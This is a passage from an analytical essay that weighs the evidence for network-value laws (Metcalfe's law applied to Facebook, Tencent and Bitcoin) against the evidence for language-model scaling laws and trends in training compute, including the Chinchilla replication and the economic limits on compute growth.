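Dividing both parts by the logarithm of user growth gives

k = 1 + ln(growth in revenue per user) / ln(user growth) = 1 + 1.568 / 0.823 ≈ 2.9.

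In the exponent relating revenue to users, 1 comes from having more users, and anything above 1 comes from earning more from each user. Facebook got 97.9% of its 2020 revenue from advertising, and its revenue per user could have risen for many reasons. For example, it could have shown people more adverts or targeted them better, or advertisers could have moved their budgets from television and print to the internet. None of these reasons requires users to benefit from other users joining.

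Suppose advertising income per user grows 25% a year for reasons unrelated to the size of the network, while the number of users grows 12.5% a year. The implied exponent is 2.9, the same as Facebook's. If user growth then slows to 6% a year and nothing else changes, the exponent rises to 4.8. A company whose user growth is slowing while its income per user keeps rising will therefore seem to follow an increasingly steep law. This could explain why the best exponent rose as Zhang and Xu added later years.

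Tencent's figures for 2018 and 2019 are an extreme case. Its users fell from 1.91 billion to 1.89 billion, while its revenue rose 19%, from $45.46 billion to $54.08 billion. Revenue should have fallen by about 2% under the n² law and by about 3% under n³. A power law fitted to these two years alone would have an exponent of roughly −16. Zhang and Xu attribute the n⁴ result to this reversal, and suggest that each user was creating more value or that Tencent was turning a larger share of that value into revenue.

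For the cube law itself, they prefer another explanation, based on Reed's idea that groups create value. They expect the value of a large social network to lie between n² and 2ⁿ. This could also explain the rising exponent. If one part of a network's value grows as n² and another as n³, the cubed part will dominate once the network is large enough. Growth in advertising would also make the exponent rise over time, so the revenue data can't separate the two explanations.

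Zhang and Xu define cost as revenue minus profit and find that a cube law also fits it best, with an error of 5.14% for Facebook. Links between users don't create costs such as wages, so a cube law evidently fits any quantity that grew quickly while the user count rose. The result also contradicts the slide that started the argument, which showed cost growing only in proportion to users. If cost and revenue both grow as n³, profit margin doesn't change with network size, so there is no critical mass to reach.

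Van Hove had proposed using cost per user as a measure of network quality, to separate the effect of better service from the effect of more users. When Zhang and Xu added this measure, the errors fell for every law. But for n, n log n and n², some of the fitted coefficients became negative, which would mean that a larger or better network earns less. Cost per user is also an awkward control because companies tend to spend more when they earn more, so it partly measures the revenue it is supposed to explain.

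Replacing revenue with another proxy changes the exponent again. The study of Facebook and Netflix found that n² best fit Facebook's revenue and a straight line best fit Netflix's. That makes sense, since Netflix subscribers mostly watch films and don't contact each other. But enterprise value, roughly what it would cost to buy the whole company including its debts, grew linearly with users for both companies. One likely reason is that share prices already include the growth investors expect. *Network Effects in Facebook*, however, estimated the company's value from 2011 to 2017 and found that value per user rose more than Metcalfe's law predicts.

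### Bitcoin and the problem of trending series

Bitcoin seems to offer a cleaner test, because its price is public every day and its transaction record gives at least a rough count of users. According to *Cryptoasset Competition and Market Concentration in the Presence of Network Effects* (Stylianou, Herlihy and colleagues, 2021), the most influential analysis is Peterson's, which compared the price with the number of wallets from 2009 to 2017 and found that Metcalfe's law fitted with an R² of 85%. Van Vliet later refined the model of user growth and raised the R² to 99%.

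These scores are weak evidence of a network law, because two unrelated quantities can score just as well if both grow steadily. Suppose that one quantity grows 30% a year and another grows 60%. Plotting the second against the first on logarithmic axes gives a perfect straight line, with an R² of 1 and a slope of ln(1.6)/ln(1.3), or about 1.8, which is the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates. If the quantities were labeled "users" and "value", this slope could be mistaken for a network law with an exponent close to Metcalfe's. Statisticians call this spurious correlation, and it is a danger whenever both series have a trend. Series that wander at random can also produce it, because each may drift in one direction for years.

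Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018) were unusually open about this problem in *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?* They compared Bitcoin's total market value with its number of active addresses on 2,782 days between July 2010 and February 2018, and found an exponent of 1.69 with an R² of 0.95. They note that the problem makes the high R² less informative, and that they assumed the causal link between users and value without testing it.

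They give several other reasons for caution. The exponent's standard error is only 0.0076, but that calculation assumes that each day's error is independent of the last. Bitcoin stayed far above or below the line for months at a time during its bubbles and crashes, so the standard error overstates the precision of the estimate. Causation can also run the other way, because a rising price attracts new users. And one person can have many addresses, so nobody knows the true number of users.

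The choice of time window mattered as much as it did for Facebook. Over one-year windows the exponent was below 2 in 83% of cases, but fits starting in 2016 gave more than 2.5. Wheatley and colleagues also fitted a levelling-off curve to the number of users. Starting the data in 2012 gave a ceiling of about 28 million users, while starting in 2010 gave 939 billion, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Yet the two curves' predictions for 2023 differed by only 28%. Wheatley and colleagues call long-term predictions from these models "effectively meaningless" but think short-term ones may be reasonable.

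Even with an uncertain exponent, the rough relation between users and price was enough to flag a fourfold gap in Bitcoin's valuation in early 2018. It implied that Bitcoin was worth $22 billion to $44 billion, depending on which of three lines was used, while the market valued it at $170 billion. Bitcoin's price fell steeply later that year.

A cointegration test is a stricter way to compare two trending series. If value follows users to the power k, then the logarithm of value minus k times the logarithm of users should stay near a constant. This difference may grow during a bubble, but it should then return to near the constant. Such series are cointegrated. If the difference drifts without tending to return, a high R² is no evidence of a stable relation. The test relies on fluctuations, so two perfectly smooth trends like the ones in the invented example would pass it trivially.

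Stylianou and colleagues report that Civitarese ran such a test on Bitcoin's price and an adjusted count of connections between wallets, and rejected Metcalfe's law. This is stronger evidence than Peterson's R², because the test was designed for data of this kind. Users may still affect the price, though, because wallets are a poor proxy for people, and a bubble that lasts for years can hide the price's tendency to return to the level the law predicts.

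Peterson later extended the analysis to 2019 and again found that the law held, but left out significant periods on the grounds that traders had manipulated the price. In those periods the price was far from what the model predicted. Manipulation may well have occurred, but if a forecaster can only recognise it by the law's failure to fit the data, then no data can disprove the law.

Stylianou and colleagues followed six cryptocurrencies from their early days to the beginning of 2020 and looked for periods in which value rose or fell by a larger percentage than the number of users. They found such periods, but not consistently enough to make network effects a reliable way to value a currency. They also concluded that earlier results, based on data up to early 2018, did not hold once the data included the later crash and recovery.

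### The case for the law

Defenders of Metcalfe's law have a good answer to part of this. In Van Hove's reanalysis of the Eurostat data, and in every period that Zhang and Xu tested for Facebook and Tencent, n² fitted better than the critics' n log n. When the later data departed from n², they rose above it, further from n log n. The study of Facebook and Netflix also found that n² still gave the best fit for Facebook after it had bought other networks. Its author takes this as evidence against the critics' argument about mergers.

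The defenders can also object to the decomposition of revenue, because rising revenue per user may result from the network effect. People spend more time on a site when more of their friends are there, so the site can show them more adverts, and advertisers will pay more to reach an audience they can't find elsewhere. Under the n² law, value per user should grow in proportion to the number of users, so Metcalfe would predict some increase in revenue per user.

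This objection is fair. Each law would explain a calculable share of the 4.80-fold rise, and other causes, such as better targeting or a growing market for online adverts, must account for the rest.

| Law | Growth in revenue per user due to the network | Growth left for other causes | Other causes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | none | 4.80-fold | +25% |
| n log n | 1.04-fold | 4.62-fold | +24% |
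| n² | 2.28-fold | 2.11-fold | +11% |
| n³ | 5.18-fold | 0.93-fold | −1% |

Every row reproduces Facebook's revenue in both years exactly. To choose between them, a researcher would need to know how much revenue per user would have grown if the number of users had stayed the same, which can't be determined from the user and revenue figures. In statistical terms, the exponent is not identified, meaning that different values fit the same data. More years of data from the same company won't help as long as its users, its advertising technology and the online advertising market all grow together.

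Revenue rose faster than the number of users at Facebook and Tencent over the periods studied. The data do not support a particular exponent for networks in general, and Netflix and the results for enterprise value show that even faster-than-proportional growth is not universal. The essay *Metcalfe's Law* dismisses the critics' case as theoretically flawed but is cautious about using the law. It observes that the constants are small, so a network may have to become enormous before the effect matters economically, and that there are hints of diseconomies of scale. It concludes that the law may be true but is too dangerous to serve as an overriding strategic principle.

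In *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law*, Wang, Wang and Jiang (2023) observe that researchers have "validated" several conflicting laws with data, and argue that empirical work can't decide between them. They instead use a theoretical model that measures a network's value by its traffic. In this model, which law holds depends on how many contacts users have and how many of those contacts receive each message. If each user's rate of sending data stays constant, no condition produces the cube law.

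They fitted every law except 2ⁿ to traffic data and declared each one confirmed, but their formulas had extra adjustable terms that made a good fit easy. Their cubic formula, for example, includes a squared term and a linear one, so it can never fit worse than their version of Metcalfe's law. Wang and colleagues are right that more curve fitting of this kind won't settle the matter, but ruling out all empirical research goes too far. A test could use changes in network size that are unrelated to the passage of time. If two networks suddenly connected to each other, for instance, researchers could compare how much their members used them just before and just after.

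Researchers still build on these laws. *Exchange Rate Determination for Cryptocurrency Mergers* (Sala and Visetti, 2026) uses them to set a fair exchange rate when two cryptocurrencies merge, and leaves calibration against real data to future work. Its theory mostly avoids choosing an exponent. It relies instead on value per user never falling as a network grows, which holds for all the laws the paper considers. But anyone pricing an actual merger would have to choose one. If two networks with a million separate users each were joined and nobody left, their combined value would stay the same under the linear law, rise by 5% under n log n, double under n² and quadruple under n³.

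## Scaling laws for training loss and for abilities

A scaling law is a fitted relation between a language model's error and its number of parameters, amount of training data or training compute. Researchers can test such a law by training models of chosen sizes on chosen amounts of text and measuring their error. Nobody could run a similar experiment on the growth of Facebook. The laws for this error are well supported, but there is weaker evidence for laws that predict a model's abilities, such as its score on an exam.

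### What the loss measures

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a large body of text. This average can't fall to zero, because text is never fully predictable.

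Researchers fit a scaling law by training many models and finding the constants that bring a formula closest to the measured losses. The usual inputs are the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). For standard models, C is about 6·N·D.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell as a power law in parameters (N), training data (D) and compute (C), as long as the other two weren't limiting performance. When compute was allocated optimally, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), so ten times as much compute lowered it by about 11%.

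"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found no bend in the data but acknowledged that the law had to fail somewhere. Its advice on allocating compute called for so little extra text as compute grew that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what the text could support. The paper put this contradiction at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (one petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations), give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. By early 2022, DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with roughly 6,700 petaflop-days.

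### Why two laws gave different advice

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make models larger, which led to large models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The table shows what the two sets of exponents imply.

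| Rise in compute | Model size, 2020 advice | Tokens, 2020 advice | Model size and tokens, 2022 advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold each |
| 1,000-fold | 155-fold | 6.5-fold | 32-fold each |

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of the difference on the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each training step. Engineers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss. The 2020 study used one schedule for all its models, so the loss recorded partway through a run was worse than it would have been if the run had been planned to stop there. At small budgets, large models get only short runs, so this made them look worse than they were. The best model size at those budgets therefore seemed smaller than it was, and the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does. Many of the 2020 models were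 also small, with under 100 million parameters.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law research, describes a study in which Porian and colleagues reproduced both results by changing other details, such as how the learning rate rises at the start of training and which parameters count towards a model's size.

DeepMind then tested the new advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. That budget was about 190 times the largest one used in one of the 2022 study's three methods, which was 3 × 10²¹ operations. DeepMind predicted that the best model for Gopher's budget would be about a quarter of Gopher's size. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored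 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

Few growth laws have passed a test that extrapolated this far. But the test compared only two large models, and Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the law.

### What ten times more compute buys

The third method in the 2022 study fitted a formula for the loss itself:

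L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training data. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 data points from a graph in the original paper by reading each point's position and colour, and left out five outliers. Their constants differed considerably from the published ones.

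| Constant | As published (unrounded value) | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 (1.6934) | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 (0.3392) | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.28 (0.2849) | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The next table shows the loss calculated from each version, first for a model of Chinchilla's size and then for ten times as much compute. In the second case, model size and training tokens each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16.

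| | As published | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Fall in loss | 3.7% | 2.7% |

Under the published constants, ten times the compute raises the typical probability given to the correct next token from 14.4% to 15.5%. This small gain applies to every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model would give the actual text about 1,300 times as much probability. The size of the fall in loss is therefore a poor guide to how useful the improvement is.

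The two fits differ most in how much improvement is left. In both, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor (29% in one and 34% in the other). But Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the published floor and only 0.16 above the refitted one. The floor of a scaling law, like the ceiling of an S-curve, is hard to estimate because no model has come close enough to show where it is.

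### Confidence intervals that were too narrow

The published fit was also much less precise than reported. The 2022 study estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, where C is training compute and a is between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, but the study probably had fewer than 500. Their own 80% interval was about 50 times wider. If compute rises a thousandfold, the highest estimate of growth in the best model size is less than 1% above the lowest under the published interval, and about 40% above it under the wider one.

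One of the lead researchers on the 2022 study confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that it stopped before finding the best constants. It also stopped early each time it refitted the data to estimate the uncertainty, so the constants barely changed from one fit to the next and looked very precise.

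Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print made the problem worse. It raises the predicted loss of a Chinchilla-sized model by about 0.021, which is 29% of the reduction in loss from using ten times the compute.

The refit supports the study's practical advice. Taken literally, the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but the refit gives about 20, which matches the study's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice after testing it under various changes to the analysis. Work that used the formula directly is less secure. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, an online summary of the replication, the research group Epoch AI says that many such results may need revising, including some of its own.

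Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but people often repeat the ratio as if it were best for every model. A company also has to pay to run the model for its users, which usually makes a smaller model the better choice, as Epoch AI points out. The smaller model then needs more than 20 tokens per parameter to reach the same loss.

### How fitting choices change the result

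The Chinchilla replication was possible because the original paper included a detailed graph. Many papers provide less information. Of the 51 that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 stated a scaling law in numbers, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 shared the code for their analysis. Most didn't report checking the law in any meaningful way. Only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

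The survey also refitted three sets of training runs while changing one decision at a time. Some decisions hardly mattered, such as using the approximation C = 6ND. Others changed the conclusion:

- When the researchers kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the law recommended fewer than 18 at large budgets. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it recommended more than 22. A laboratory that never tries the best ratio may therefore fail to find it.
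- Using one learning rate for every model, instead of finding the best rate for each, produced very different laws.
- On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a search that began from the published constants ended up almost exactly where it started. A wider search found a better fit elsewhere.
- The 2020 formula repeatedly gave the absurd result that the best amount of training data was a single data point. The survey suggests that missing details in the 2020 paper may be partly to blame.

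The choice of formula matters even when the candidates all fit the data well. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a new one that borrows a feature of the 2020 law. On one large set of runs, their R² scores were 0.995 and 0.998, respectively. When extrapolated to larger models, the Chinchilla formula had about three times the error of the new one. In the test furthest from the data, however, the two errors were within about 6% of each other.

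### From loss to benchmark scores

People who use AI care about what it can do, and loss is only a proxy for that. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

The usual method adds a conversion step. Researchers first predict the loss from the compute, then predict the benchmark score from the loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the common formula for the second stage as

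score = a·σ(b·(L − l₀)) + c

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and the other letters are fitted constants. Suppose a four-option test has c = 25%, the score from guessing, with a = 75%, b = −10 and l₀ = 1.90 (all invented). A loss of 1.94 then gives a score of 55%, and a loss of 1.86 gives 70%, so a fall in loss of about 4% adds 15 percentage points.

Small errors in the loss law likewise become large errors in predicted scores. With unlimited compute and text, the highest possible score on this test would be 92% if the published loss floor of 1.69 is right, but 77% if the refitted floor of 1.82 is right. Similarly, Gopher and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points apart on MMLU, although the published formula gives them losses of 1.99 and 1.94, and the refit gives 2.00 and 1.97.

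Scores on many tasks don't follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were erratic, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

The result also depended on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training dataset looked better when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, and another looked better when they measured it on computer code. Scores on a commonsense test went up and down in the first study but followed a clean trend in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues.

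The 39% comes from one set of models and one definition of a predictable trend, so it isn't a fixed share of all abilities. Performance on a task can follow a regular S-curve and still be hard to extrapolate. One task in the second study seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses were too similar, and the trend became clearer over a wider range of losses.

Two papers from 2026 are more encouraging. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites a finding by Krajewski and colleagues that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that logistic laws predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56%. A neural network that learned from earlier models' results, without assuming any type of curve, had an average error of 1.99%. An average error below 4% is good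 enough for many purposes, although it can hide large errors on individual tasks.

Sudden jumps are harder to forecast because if every small model scores zero on a test, the scores give no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to the questions so that smaller models can answer some of them. It fits accuracy as a function of compute and the amount of help, then uses the fitted law to predict how the largest models will do with no hints. These joint laws fit the data closely, but a forecaster who uses them has to assume that the relation between hints and accuracy carries over to larger models.

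Even a good conversion curve applies to a particular way of building models. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), models with nearly identical loss can perform substantially differently on tasks, and nobody had tested earlier forecasting methods on hard reasoning benchmarks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Further training after a model has learned to predict text can also raise its scores a great deal, and a law based only on the original training compute doesn't account for that gain.

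### Reinforcement learning

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, an automatic checker usually marks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The natural measure is the pass rate, the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate R with an S-curve:

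R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour).

In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and set aside 1,000 problems for measurement. They fitted the S-curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The new results followed the prediction closely. The S-curve's ceiling was 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same early data had a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed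 at 0.645.

This strongly supports the S-curve, with two reservations. The search for the S-curve's ceiling covered only values from 0.45 to 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0, although the best value was well inside that range. The researchers were also looking for a recipe that scaled predictably. Some alternatives became unstable long before 50,000 GPU-hours, so the success doesn't extend to reinforcement learning in general.

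The ceiling can easily go unnoticed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this S-curve with a law in which the pass rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute, and both had an average R² above 0.99. Their predictions were highly reliable in maths up to twice the fitted compute, but varied more in coding and planning.

The table shows why the two laws' predictions can agree for so long. It lists the share of the total possible gain that each law predicts with B = 1.70, the value from the 100,000-hour run.

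| Compute, relative to the midpoint | S-curve | Equal gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 76% |
| 4 | 91% | 103% |
| 8 | 97% | 129% |

The laws match exactly at the first three points, and then the equal-gain law passes the ceiling. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, performance typically levels off only late in training, far beyond the compute available to most researchers. Most published runs therefore can't show where their ceiling is.

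A ceiling fitted in one experiment can rise when the training setup changes, so it isn't a limit on AI in general. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger models also raised it, and one larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. Any score with a maximum of 100% must also flatten eventually, even if the underlying ability keeps growing, because the test runs out of problems the model can't solve.

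The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so they couldn't show how well the skill carried over to other tasks. On a separate maths competition, scores rose along with the held-out score. But when the researchers trained on small batches of problems, scores on outside tests stalled early while the held-out score kept rising.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to forecast abilities from text training alone. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that scaling laws for text training take the later use of the model as given, while laws for reinforcement learning take the starting model as given. A forecast that covers both stages must account for how they interact, which the paper studies in models that learn chess.

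### What laboratories can predict

Laboratories use small training runs to plan large ones. Some of the resulting predictions have come true, which is the best objection to a sceptic.

| Prediction | Evidence used | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best model size for Gopher's budget | Over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters | One model with 70 billion parameters | It beat a model four times its size |
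| Pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter model | Results up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | Ceiling of 0.645 predicted, about 0.65 observed |
| Pass rate of a larger model | Results up to 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | Results followed the curve closely |

Some laboratories have tried to predict benchmark scores as well. Lourie and colleagues list OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 among the early attempts to predict scores directly from a model's size, data or compute, and Meta's report on Llama 3 among those that predicted the loss on a particular task first and then the score. These forecasts cover chosen tests and models that the laboratory is about to build with a recipe it already knows, so success at them gives limited support to a forecast of what AI in general will be able to do.

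Within those limits, scaling laws have much better support than the network laws. Facebook's figures couldn't separate the effect of more users from other causes of growth. In a training experiment, researchers can change the amount of text or the model's size while holding the other fixed, and so measure each effect separately. They can also repeat a run. Three repeats of one reinforcement-learning experiment gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, and Khatri and colleagues used that variation to judge how large a difference between two recipes had to be to be meaningful. When the Chinchilla fit turned out to be wrong, other researchers could find the error and correct it.

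Popular versions of the laws tend to lose these advantages. The claim that "more compute reliably makes AI smarter" replaces loss with intelligence, which nobody measured in the experiments. The slogan that intelligence is the log of resources also changes the type of curve. A logarithmic law gives the same gain for every tenfold rise in compute, but with the published Chinchilla constants, the first tenfold rise lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051.

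The popular versions also leave out the supply of text. In the 2022 experiments, no model was trained on the same text twice, and the projections call for about 21 trillion tokens to train a model with a trillion parameters. A laboratory that runs short of new text can still buy more compute, but the fitted law no longer describes the results of using it.

Finally, a scaling law doesn't specify when loss will fall. The fall from 1.94 to 1.86 requires a tenfold increase in training compute, which could take two years or five, depending on how fast compute grows. Using the law to make a forecast for a particular year therefore also requires a growth law for compute, which has its own uncertainties.

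## Trends in compute, efficiency and price

People often merge the growth of training compute with improvements in algorithmic efficiency (how much compute better methods save) and changes in the price of using a model with a given ability. Researchers have measured compute growth fairly well and efficiency growth poorly, while the rate of price change depends heavily on the ability chosen. The trends also overlap, so multiplying them can count the same progress twice.

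### Training compute

The best-known law for training compute comes from OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute*. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go.

OpenAI estimated training compute either by counting the operations in a model or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization rate. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop-days. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, an error that is small compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

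The choice of systems mattered more, because OpenAI selected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. The original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, used only 0.089 petaflop-days, roughly 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero.

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in September 2012. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months from then until March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, it would have doubled 37 times and reached about 7 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, so the projection is about 3,600 times too high. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, gives about the same estimate for GPT-4, based on roughly 24,000 chips.

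Even rounding matters in a projection this long. OpenAI also described the trend as tenfold growth a year, but a 3.4-month doubling time is 11.5-fold growth a year. Using the rounded rate lowers the projection by a factor of 4.5, though it is still about 800 times too high.

The trend could not last that long because the hardware would have become too expensive. OpenAI wrote that the trend came mainly from researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars. Suppose a run used $5 million of hardware in 2018 and chips then became 1.5 times more cost-effective each year. Five more years at the 3.4-month rate would have required about $135 billion of hardware for one model. OpenAI did warn that cost would eventually limit growth and that past trends could not be used to predict when.

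*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems, while the 2018 analysis covered about 15. The table compares its rates with OpenAI's and with Epoch AI's later ones.

| Estimate | Models counted | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Selected large systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
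| 2022, same period | All notable systems | 2012–2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5-fold |
| 2022, ordinary systems | Notable systems except the largest | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| 2022, large systems | Systems with unusually high compute | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| 2024 | Top ten by compute at release | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold |
| 2026 | Leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

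OpenAI's rate was about right for its own period, since Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for the same years. Extending it to later years would have been a mistake, because growth slowed. Compute doubled every 3.0 months among seven large systems from 2015 to 2017 (R² = 0.95), but every 8.7 months among the 15 large systems that followed.

Sevilla and colleagues suggest that a separate group of systems trained with unusually large amounts of compute appeared in late 2015, and that OpenAI's analysis mixed them with ordinary ones. But they first chose the members of this group by eye and then set a threshold to match. They acknowledge that a single trend that slowed would also explain the data.

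Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the latest figure: fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over five years, that range compounds to between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold.

Extrapolating such rates has correctly predicted the training compute of later models in a few tests. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth rates between 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold a year, depending on which models it counted. Starting from GPT-3's compute, those rates predict between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations for March 2023, a range that includes GPT-4's compute. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended a rate of fourfold to fivefold a year. Starting from GPT-4's compute, that rate predicts 5 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. However, companies now publish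 little about their training runs, so recent estimates are less certain.

### What could slow the growth of compute

Compute is easier to forecast than most quantities in AI because it depends on purchases and construction that outsiders can partly observe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the inputs with real predictive value. But compute grows only while companies can find the money, chips and power.

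**Training time.** Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to more chips, better chips and longer training. It estimates that the length of training runs has multiplied by 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027. If they then stop lengthening and nothing else changes, annual growth in training compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Companies could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster.

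*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 3.5-fold a year. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by five of the largest investors, including Microsoft and Amazon, was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

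**Chips.** Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than total supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply.

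If chips keep becoming 1.49 times more cost-effective each year, the current rate, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to sustain fourfold annual growth in compute. Investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach about $7 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

**Power and construction.** AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, and building a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because companies need new data centres, then new power plants, then new chip factories. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

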